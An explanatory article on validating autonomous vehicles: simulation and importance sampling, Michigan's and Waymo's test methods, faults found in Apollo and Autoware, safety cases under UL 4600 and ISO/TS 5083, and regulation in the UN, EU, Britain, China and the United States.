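Suppose a vehicle cuts in 12 meters ahead, traveling 8 meters per second slower than the car behind. A driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds has 6.4 meters left and must brake at 5 m/s², which is hard but possible. A driver who takes 1.2 seconds has 2.4 meters left and would need 13 m/s², more than the tires can deliver. A driverless car that crashes in this test therefore fails if the standard is the faster driver, but passes if it is the slower one. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably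 Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the share of preventable collisions depends strongly on the choice of driver model.

Waymo's model of an attentive driver responds faster when a situation develops more suddenly, a relationship the company's researchers fitted to recordings of real drivers. Engineers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, then use whichever turns out best, although a person would have to choose without knowing the outcome. They also hold the car to a stricter response time when the conflict involves a pedestrian or cyclist. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the responding driver with the model prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk. The model is a higher bar than the average driver because nobody is that attentive all the time, but Waymo sets the response times itself.

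### Measuring coverage

Testing every combination of six parameters, with ten values each, takes a million runs for a single type of cut-in. Nobody tests every combination, so engineers have to show that the tests they did run were enough.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses coverage as a level of confidence. The Michigan team assumes that a car that passes one test would probably also pass similar ones. An easy test covers a wide range of similar cases and a hard test covers a narrow range, so the dangerous part of the range needs more tests. The team adds tests until passing all of them would give 95 percent confidence that the car has the skill.

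That assumption can fail for software, because a tiny change may push a number past a threshold. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo allowed a lane change only if the centers of the two lanes were at most 3.8 meters apart. On one simulated road they were 3.88 meters apart, so the car never changed lanes and got stuck before its turn. If the centers had been 10 centimeters closer, the test would have passed without revealing the problem.

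Testers who have the source code can also measure how much of it their tests run. The SafePlanner tests ran 84 percent of the functions they targeted in Apollo's planner and covered 63 percent of its decisions. This measure shows which parts the tests missed, but code that the tests run can still be wrong. It helps little with a large neural network, because nearly every test runs the same code.

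Developers can also compare their list of scenarios with what happens on the road. Waymo reviewed 419 conflicts in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation predicted that the car would otherwise have crashed. Its list had no matching scenario for 106 of them, or 25 percent. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a driveway or parking spot in some unexpected way. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. The missing share may be lower for ordinary conflicts, since this sample included only ones that the software would have handled badly.

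### Concentrating on danger without biasing the result

Engineers who test only dangerous situations learn how the car fails but not how often it would fail in real traffic. Engineers can learn both by using importance sampling.

Suppose one in 1,000 cut-ins is dangerously close, and a car crashes in a tenth of those and in none of the others, so its true crash rate is one in 10,000 cut-ins. Testers who simulate cut-ins as they occur in traffic must run about 500,000 simulations to see 50 crashes.

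Suppose they make half of the simulated cut-ins dangerous. In 1,000 tests, about 500 are dangerous and 50 end in a crash. This 5 percent crash rate is too high because dangerous cut-ins are 500 times as common in the tests as in traffic. To correct for this, the testers count each crash as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. The 50 crashes then count as 0.1 of a crash in 1,000 tests, which is the true rate of one in 10,000. They get the same answer with 500 times fewer tests.

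The method works well only if the testers know roughly where the car fails. Suppose the car also has an unsuspected fault that makes it crash in one of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins. The fault doubles the car's true crash rate, but the 500 ordinary tests have only a 5 percent chance of revealing it. If one of those tests did end in a crash, it would count as 0.999/0.5, or about two crashes, and the estimate would jump to 21 times its former value. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but a team that runs the tests once will probably miss the fault and get an estimate about half the true rate.

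In a longer drive, the testers have to multiply together the corrections for every moment when they altered the traffic. If each of 100 corrections raises or lowers the drive's weight by 10 percent, the final weight can be anywhere from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000, so a few drives can dominate the result. The Michigan researchers therefore alter only one vehicle at a time, and only when a crash is possible.

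### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the driverless one to decide when to do something dangerous. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because dangerous moments were so rare in the training data.

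The researchers solved this by deleting the uneventful moments and joining up the rest, so that the network trains only on moments from which a crash could soon follow. Mcity, the university's test facility, gives the example of another driver running a red light. In one experiment, the researchers discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

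The researchers rewarded the network for making the weighted estimate less variable, not for causing as many crashes as possible, which is the wrong goal when measuring a crash rate. When they let the network collect its own training data as it learned, crashes became more frequent but the final estimate was too low. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate policy that stayed the same throughout.

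In the basic experiment, a car drove 400 meters on a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed 1.58 times per 10 million drives in ordinary traffic and 3.21 times per 1,000 drives in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates matched. To estimate the rate to within 30 percent, the testers needed 190 million drives in ordinary traffic but 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all experiments, the reported speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

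In the basic experiment, the testers needed about 91,000 drives in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million ordinary drives. This was a reduction by a factor of about 2,100, although crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic. The reduction was smaller than the increase in crash frequency because the testers needed about 290 crashes instead of 30. The crashes had unequal weights, and a crash with a tiny weight adds little information.

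The method also needs to predict which maneuvers would endanger the car. In their 2026 tests, Liu and colleagues make these predictions with a model of human driving instead of the car itself. A driverless car may fail where a person wouldn't, like the car with the unsuspected fault in ordinary cut-ins, so the model could miss some dangerous maneuvers. To reduce this risk, the team keeps some randomness in the choice of maneuvers.

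### The University of Michigan's two-part test

The Michigan team wants an independent organization to test driverless cars without access to their software. The team proposes a test of basic skills, similar to a human driving test, and a longer drive through simulated traffic. It tried both on Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system.

The skills test covered 14 situations, with 783 cases in all, and the team ran each case three times. A single collision meant failing that skill. Autoware passed six: responding to a cut-in, following a car, responding to a car that drifts over from the next lane, yielding to a pedestrian at a crosswalk, dealing with a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light. It failed the other eight:

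| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 71% |
| Oncoming car turns left across the path | 56% |
| Another car merges into the roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turns right in front | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

The figure of six out of 14 doesn't show how much the failures differed. Autoware failed the left turn because of seven collisions in 273 runs, while it hit the pedestrian in most runs. Among the passes, the team judged the response to cut-ins overcautious in 81 percent of runs, and a car that brakes too hard risks being hit from behind.

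For the driving test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity's streets, which include roundabouts and six intersections with traffic lights. Simulated human drivers sometimes overlooked a nearby vehicle for a while, as real drivers do. After weighting, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of 3.00 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan.

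This result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, since Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match systems such as Waymo's. It is also an easy case for the method. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, even 32,000 miles of unaltered simulation would produce about 96 crashes. A car that crashes as often as people do would need 32 million miles, so choosing dangerous moments to simulate would matter far more.

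The drive also exposed faults that the separate skill cases would probably have missed. When a car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. Autoware also took its right of way in roundabouts even when other drivers clearly weren't going to stop. At one intersection, it stopped on a green light for a car facing a red one because its prediction software didn't account for traffic lights.

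The team also ran tests on a real track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still have a 6 percent chance of passing ten drawn at random.

### Searching a planner for faults

A team that can read the source code can aim its tests more precisely. In Apollo 7.0, the planner sorts every situation into one of 14 types, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. Kim and colleagues found 80 possible transitions between types and could test 30 of them in their simulator. They combined these transitions with 32 ways in which one nearby vehicle could interfere, based on ISO 34502. A program then repeatedly changed that vehicle's position, speed and movements, keeping the versions that brought the car closest to trouble.

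In 20,635 tests, the car behaved hazardously 520 times. At most 113 of these failures were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck, failed to reach its destination or botched an emergency stop. The researchers traced the 520 failures to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown, and repaired four without noticeable side effects.

A fault in how Apollo handles stop signs can leave the car stuck for good. Apollo stops at a sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only its stop-sign routine can remove the wall. In some tests, the car planned a new route just after its front end had crossed the stop line. The planner then classified the car as no longer at a stop sign and switched to another routine, which left the wall in place. Another fault caused a crash. The car detected a stopped vehicle 20 meters ahead and needed only 6.5 meters to stop, but software that smooths the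 ride prevented it from braking fully.

The 520 failures make up 2.5 percent of the tests, but that isn't a failure rate for real driving. The search deliberately favored scenarios likely to cause failures, and the researchers did not weight the results to correct for this. The tests also included no pedestrians and only one other vehicle. They don't show that Baidu's robotaxis have the same faults.

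The guided search found ten distinct faults in nine hours, compared with four for random testing. But Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that methods based on reinforcement learning tend to exploit known failures and leave much of the search space unexplored. A rising count of failures therefore doesn't mean that the tests cover more of that space.

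### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Before offering driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran its software through more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, 48 percent of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. The engineers started with the scenarios they had used in the Phoenix suburbs and added new ones. Waymo's cars had recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, so the new scenarios included a person breaking out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and someone jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

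Most scenarios used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track, using mannequins where a person would have been in danger. Engineers could shift the position or speed of the other road user to make the situation harder. For scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as a conflict with a light rail train, they simulated the sensor data as well.

Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups. In each one, the car had to cause no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the model driver. This prevents good results with cyclists, say, from hiding bad results with cars that run red lights. The software met the criterion, but Kusano and colleagues did not publish the figures for each group, so outsiders can't tell how far it outperformed the model driver in each one.

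The tests cover only conflicts that somebody else starts. They would not have caught the school bus failures in 2025 or the cars' entry into closed freeway lanes in 2026, because Waymo's car made the wrong move each time. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes other scenario tests for basic driving skills. Waymo may have changed those tests by 2025, but whatever tests it was using then did not stop its cars from wrongly passing school buses.

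The collision count also leaves out crashes in which a third driver hits the car after it brakes, since predicting that driver's behavior would require another model. This gap is significant because other vehicles often hit Waymo's cars from behind.

### How well simulation predicts the road

A simulated test is informative only if the car would behave the same way on a real street. Sensor errors are one reason it might not. The Michigan team gave Autoware the true position of every object, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors, and a real car would probably do worse. Waymo's recorded sensor data avoid much of this problem, but a recording shows the scene only from where the car was at the time. If new software brakes earlier, the simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have detected from a different position.

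Simulated people may also behave differently from real ones. The other car in Michigan's cut-in never reacts, while a real driver might see the danger and swerve back. For its driving test, the team compared its simulated human drivers with real ones and found 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates are close partly because the team had adjusted how often its simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics. The comparison also doesn't show that people would behave the same way around a driverless car.

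Before each launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, and in most scenarios the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it brakes no earlier. Waymo concludes that the simulator is more likely to overstate the risk of a collision than to understate it.

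The check is useful but fairly weak. It compares total collisions, so the simulator could predict the wrong ones and still pass. Waymo can run it only with soft targets such as mannequins, but 52 percent of the scenarios involve another vehicle. Waymo also ran the whole set about ten times with the same software, and the results seldom varied by more than 1.5 percent. This shows that the simulator's results are consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate.

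Even with a perfect simulator, engineers can tune a car to its tests. Waymo uses a fixed set of scenarios to compare releases, and engineers can run the same set on individual changes during development. If they fix every failure, the car's score will rise faster than its safety. A company could hide some scenarios from its developers or create new ones for each release, though new ones would make releases harder to compare. The Michigan driving test makes such tuning difficult because the traffic is different on every lap.

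No simulator can include a situation that nobody has thought of, unless its traffic happens to produce it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) reported that Waymo's cars had avoided all collisions with fixed objects, even counting simulated collisions that would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Waymo's cars later hit chains and gates, which led to a recall in 2025. To find missing situations, Waymo keeps comparing its scenario library with what its cars encounter and replays old driving logs with new software. The library misses fewer situations over time, but some are added only after a car has handled them badly.

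The most convincing evidence for a simulator would be a correct prediction of how often a car crashes on real roads. Waymo's good road record is consistent with its simulated results but can't confirm them, because its scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so they don't predict a crash rate. Michigan's method does predict one, but the team has tested it only in simulation and on tracks. A company could publish a prediction before it enters a new city and compare it with the first months of driving. It would be best to predict minor collisions, because serious ones are too rare to give a useful count in that time. If the simulator predicted 40 minor collisions in the first million miles, chance would typically move the count by about six, so a count of 60 would show that the simulation had missed something.

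## Building and auditing the safety case

A company that has restricted where its cars drive, tested them and counted their crashes still has to use the results to show that the risk is acceptable. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil wrote safety cases long before driverless cars existed. California now requires a safety case before a company can put driverless cars into commercial service.

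### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car can stop within 40 meters from 30 mph on a wet road." The evidence for this claim might be brake tests on a wet track. The argument explains why the tests support the claim, for example because the track is as slippery as any wet road in the operational design domain (ODD) and the test cars have the same brakes as the fleet.

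Every argument also depends on assumptions, such as that mechanics replace worn tires on schedule. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a known reason the claim might be false despite the evidence, such as spilled oil in this example. The writers have to answer each defeater with more evidence or accept it as part of the residual risk.

The claim "the car is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so a safety case divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support or refute.

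### A small case for closed freeway lanes

Suppose a safety case includes the claim "the car does not enter closed freeway lanes." Its writers first have to define "closed." If their definition covers only cones and signs, the claim excludes police traffic breaks, and nobody has to supply evidence about them.

The argument could be that the company steers its cars away from closures it knows about, and that a car stays out of any others it meets. This fragment shows what would have to be true:

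| Sub-claim | Supporting evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Routing keeps cars away from planned closures | A comparison of highway agencies' schedules with the closures that cars found | Crews start early or close a different ramp |
| The car recognizes other closures in time | Missed closures per 1,000 encounters, counted separately for night, rain, ramps and cone layouts | A layout that no log or test contains |
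| The planner ranks staying out above everything except avoiding an imminent collision | A review of the ranking, and simulations that combine closures with debris and merging trucks | New prediction software changes what the planner treats as a hazard |
| A car that is unsure can stop safely and get help quickly | Track tests, and drills in which many cars request help at once | The shoulder is full of equipment |
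| After one car enters, staff keep the others away | Drills that measure how long this takes | Several cars arrive within a minute |

The last sub-claim can't prevent the initial mistake, but it would have mattered on May 18, 2026, when seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area.

An assessor can estimate how much each defense contributes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 trips a week would cross a closure, 9,000 of those closures are on an agency's schedule, and routing avoids 95 percent of the scheduled ones. The cars then meet 1,450 closures a week, including 1,000 unscheduled closures and 450 that routing missed. If cars enter one in 1,000 of the closures they meet, the fleet enters closed lanes about three times every two weeks. Perfect routing around scheduled closures would reduce these entries by less than a third.

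If the company will accept only one entry a year, the cars can fail at most once in about 75,000 encounters. By the rule of three, showing this would take 225,000 encounters without an entry, or three years of driving. The company would therefore have to rely mostly on simulation and track tests, and it would need evidence that these are realistic. It could also keep its cars off freeways at the hours when crews usually close lanes.

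### What one incursion does to the argument

One incursion disproves the claim as worded. If the claim is instead that incursions happen at most once in 75,000 encounters, one incursion doesn't disprove it but can weaken it a lot. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident in that rate and believes the only alternative is one in 1,000. If a car enters a closed lane once in the first week's 1,450 encounters, the assessor's confidence should fall to about 33 percent, because a week with one entry is 18 times as likely at the higher rate.

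The company then has to find out which sub-claims failed. In Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs for planned ramp closures, so both routing and recognition had failed. Waymo's account of the Bay Area incursions doesn't show whether recognition or the planner's ranking needs more repair.

An incursion also casts doubt on other claims that rest on the same evidence. If a simulator had predicted that the car would recognize those cones, the simulator's results for roadworks on city streets would become less credible too. The fall incursions happened after Waymo's fix, so they weaken the evidence Waymo relied on when it judged the fix good enough. Waymo needs a better way to judge its next fix.

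### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organization UL, lists topics that a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment of the case. It doesn't specify which sensors a car must have, how many miles it must drive or how many crashes are acceptable. A company can use it for a car with lidar or a car with only cameras, as long as it can make a sound argument that the car is safe.

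*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes how UL 4600 complements ISO/TS 5083, a newer document from the International Organization for Standardization. UL 4600 covers the vehicle, the infrastructure it relies on and the company's processes, including its software tools and safety culture. ISO/TS 5083 focuses more on engineering work, such as designing for safety from the start, verifying the system in layers and monitoring it after launch. In ISO/TS 5083, the safety case is proof that a particular feature is acceptably safe in a particular environment.

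An engineer following ISO/TS 5083 would derive requirements for routing, recognition and planning around closed lanes, then verify each part and the whole car. A UL 4600 assessor would check whether the safety case covers temporary closures, whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the company has dealt with the doubts. Neither document sets an acceptable number of incursions.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

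Waymo uses its Safety Framework to approve each release, and a separate safety case to explain the framework and test whether it is reliable. In the safety case, Waymo therefore argues mainly that its decision process leads to safe cars, release after release. That makes sense for software that changes every few weeks, but it also means that a serious failure on the road is evidence against the decision process as well as the release.

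In *Building a credible case for safety*, Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues set out two tests for a safety case. The acceptance criteria have to be sufficient, meaning that a car that meets them all is safe enough. The evaluation also has to be credible, so that when reviewers conclude the car meets a criterion, it does. An evaluation using a simulator that never shows construction zones would not be credible, even if the criteria were perfect. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) presents the method as a "measuring stick" that others can use to compare safety frameworks.

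Favarò and colleagues list the criteria that Waymo applies to each release:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable check for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results against a model driver when others cause the conflict |
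| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road compliance | How often the car obeys traffic rules, especially high-priority ones |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones turn up |
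| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the fleet for new hazards and act on them |

Each method has an owner, who recommends a target. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes them harder to lower once the results are known. After the evaluation, the owners report how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior managers and engineers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the final decision on the release.

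The board can approve a release, reject it or approve it with limits. It can exclude denser fog, cap the fleet's mileage, give some cities fewer miles than others or install the software in stages. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past.

The board's final judgment is qualitative because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. Two careful boards could therefore read the same twelve reports and disagree. For example, the criteria don't determine whether to approve a release that reduces predicted collisions by 10 percent but leaves twice as many cars stranded.

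### What TÜV SÜD checked

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programs. The auditors reviewed how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the case, and interviewed employees to check that they followed the written policies. They used guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for this kind of structured argument. For remote assistance, they examined training and watched the operation for several days.

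Waymo reported that both programs conformed to the guidance. Its announcement mentions no driving tests and no findings on whether Waymo's safety targets are strict enough or whether its cars meet them. Auditors can confirm that a company has policies for linking claims to evidence, and that employees follow them, without finding out whether the evidence is right.

Two failures soon after the announcement show the difference. Remote assistants were overloaded during the San Francisco blackout, and an agent gave a wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Neither event proves the audit wrong, because a company with a good training program can still have too few agents for an emergency, and a trained agent can still make a mistake.

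A more demanding auditor would choose claims at random, obtain the raw driving logs and repeat the analysis. If 10 percent of the claims in a large case lacked adequate support, an auditor who checked 20 claims this way would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

### Objections and replies

A company writes a safety case to get permission to operate, so it has a reason to look for favorable evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to prove it safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

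In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that a type of plane that had flown for 30 years must be safe. A company could make the same mistake about a fleet of self-driving cars that has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

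Waymo tries to limit this bias by having certified safety experts write the safety case, separately from the people who develop and run the methods. The owners of the methods check that the experts described their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting engineers defend their own work, but all the reviewers are internal.

Outsiders also can't check evidence that the company keeps to itself. In October 2025, someone on a system-safety mailing list asked whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case. Peter Ladkin, a retired professor who has long worked on system safety, didn't know of one, although he thought California and Arizona had probably each had their own (Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*). Companies can reply that publishing a full case would reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A regulator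 could read it in confidence, but would need staff with the skill and time to challenge it.

Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab thinks companies would gain trust by being more open about what their cars can't do (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). They could publish the known doubts from their safety cases without revealing how the software works.

The lack of an agreed threshold is a harder problem. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) identifies acceptance criteria as a minor weakness in both EU and UN rules. Reimer told Nusca that automated cars have to be "magnitudes safer" than people. If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo meets the threshold for serious-injury crashes but not for injury crashes overall. Whether its record is good enough therefore depends on who chooses the threshold and the measure.

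A single threshold could also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, a problem discussed in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. If driverless cars instead killed 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians, total deaths would halve but pedestrian deaths would double. Waymo's figures don't suggest such a transfer, since the company reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. A safety case should still include a separate claim for each group, because the pattern could change with a new city or software release.

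The hardest objection to answer is that a safety case can't include evidence about hazards nobody has listed. It can include claims about the search for hazards, such as how often the fleet still meets new kinds of situation. Tracking new situations wouldn't have exposed the school bus defect, which came from a software change rather than a new situation on the road.

A company can estimate how many faults its testing misses by planting some of its own. Suppose engineers secretly add 50 faults to a trial version of the software and the testers find 45, or 90 percent. If the same tests also find 18 real faults, the software probably had about 20, so about two remain. This estimate is too optimistic if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely for faults that nobody would think to plant.

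### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Offshore oil provides some weak evidence that safety cases improve safety. After the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. Reported oil and gas leaks became less frequent over the following decades. But Britain also moved oversight to a different regulator and required emergency shutdown valves at about the same time, so it's hard to tell how much the safety cases contributed.

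Nobody has compared similar driverless fleets with and without a safety case. Waymo has a safety case and a low crash rate, but its sensors, maps and choice of roads could explain the low rate. It also had a safety case when its cars passed stopped school buses. The best argument for a safety case is therefore that it makes a company state in advance what it believes, so others can tell when the company was wrong.

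### Keeping the case true after launch

A claim can become false when a company changes its software, enters a new city or adds more cars. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each one is a measurement linked to a claim, with a value at which the company has to treat the claim as doubtful. For the closed-lane case, the indicators might look like this, with invented trigger values:

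| Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned closures missing from the car's map | 2 percent in a week | Stop night freeway trips in that agency's area |
| Closures that a car recognizes late but still avoids | 5 in a week | Investigate, and delay the next release |
| Entries into a closed lane | 1 | Keep every car off that stretch within ten minutes |
| Entries at two sites within 30 days | 2 | Suspend all driverless freeway trips |

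Counting late recognitions is useful because it gives staff a warning before a car enters a closed lane. Suppose late recognition normally happens once in 1,000 encounters, or an average of 1.45 times a week. An alarm set at five a week would then go off by chance about once a year. If a software change tripled the rate, the count would reach five in 44 percent of weeks, so staff would probably notice within two or three weeks. An alarm set at three would detect the change sooner, but it would also cause a false alarm about every six weeks, and staff might stop taking it seriously.

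Installing new software in stages also limits the harm from a mistake. If a defect would cause ten incidents a week across 4,000 cars, it would cause one every two weeks in a trial of 200 cars. But the trial would have only a 39 percent chance of revealing the defect in its first week. The first incident that Waymo linked to the school bus defect came a month after the release, when much of the fleet already had the software. A longer trial would have helped only if the test cars had encountered enough school buses.

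The company needs people who can act on the indicators. At Waymo, staff monitor the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix freeway closures on April 20, 2026, the day after five cars drove into them, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The Safety Board decided on a recall 58 days after the first event, and the restrictions Waymo imposed in the meantime didn't prevent further incursions in May.

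A rule for suspending service should also state the conditions for resuming it. Public accounts of California's freeway order include no figure for how reliably Waymo's cars must handle closures before they return to service. One possible standard is at most one failure in 10,000 closures. Showing that the cars meet it would take about 30,000 successful encounters, or 60 nights if 100 cars with specialists at the wheel each met five closures a night. An encounter should count as a success only if the specialist did not intervene, and a simulation should check what would have happened without each intervention.

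Recalls make some of these failures public. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as Waymo's sixth, and the company filed two more in November. Each recall identifies something the software should have done but didn't. An assessor can check which claim in the safety case that failure contradicts, and if it contradicts none, the case was incomplete.

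### Approval and self-certification

The European Union uses type approval, which means an authority has to approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which manufacturers themselves declare that a vehicle meets the federal standards, and the regulator can act later if it finds a defect. An approval authority can therefore reject a weak safety case before launch, while under self-certification the regulator may see the safety case only after something has gone wrong.

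| Jurisdiction | Who decides before launch | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority | Not yet in force |
| European Union | An approval authority | In force, with a limit on numbers for most uses |
| Great Britain | The transport secretary | Full system expected by late 2027 |
| China | National ministries and cities | Pilot programs and local rules |
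| United States, federal | The manufacturer | Rules on driving behavior in development |
| California | Two state agencies | In force, with some provisions still being phased in |

**United Nations.** The UN forum produced two texts because its members belong to two treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognize each other's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States and China, but has no legal effect until a country adopts it into its own law. A Japanese delegate explained that both rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

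Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the draft of the global text. Manufacturers must define the ODD, argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and investigate and report safety problems after launch. Authorities can demand audits or further tests. Some requirements are strict but hard to measure. For example, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision," but a court or regulator would have to decide what counts as causing one.

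In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote. But the United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice for Regulation 185 on July 30, giving countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

**European Union.** The EU has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, but generally limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. A fleet the size of Waymo's would take nearly three years to register if all the cars were of one type. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission prepares to lift the limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h (19 mph) and must never hit anyone who crosses their path. Such an absolute rule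 is practical only because the ODD is narrow. A car in a parking garage can slow to walking pace whenever its view is blocked. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines type approval, authorization to drive without a human and regulation during use, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). To be authorized, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally." In June 2026, the government published draft safety principles for judging this in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The ten principles aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation on the draft closed in September.

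The principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of how each fleet performs. The roads minister expects the whole system to be ready by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses*, 2026). Companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless passenger services since May 2026, but by early September no service was using one. Cars from the British company Wayve were carrying Uber passengers in London under ordinary private-hire licenses, which require a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

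Companies also need government permission in China. In 2023 four national ministries opened a pilot program in which carmakers and fleet operators apply together to use Level 3 and Level 4 cars on designated roads. Cities also make rules, as Shenzhen and Beijing have done. China supported the UN text but would have to adopt it into national law.

**United States.** No federal standard specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. According to Sidley, federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which makes it difficult to base one on whether an argument is convincing. NHTSA can still investigate defects and seek recalls. In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced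 in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and is intended to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

For now, states decide whether driverless cars may operate, and California's rules are the most detailed. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy the cars and another from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April that require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for the car's hardware, software and operations. Manufacturers must also complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one.

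The mileage requirement gives little direct evidence of safety. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on the injury crash rate is still 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. The DMV therefore has to rely far more on the safety case than on the test miles.

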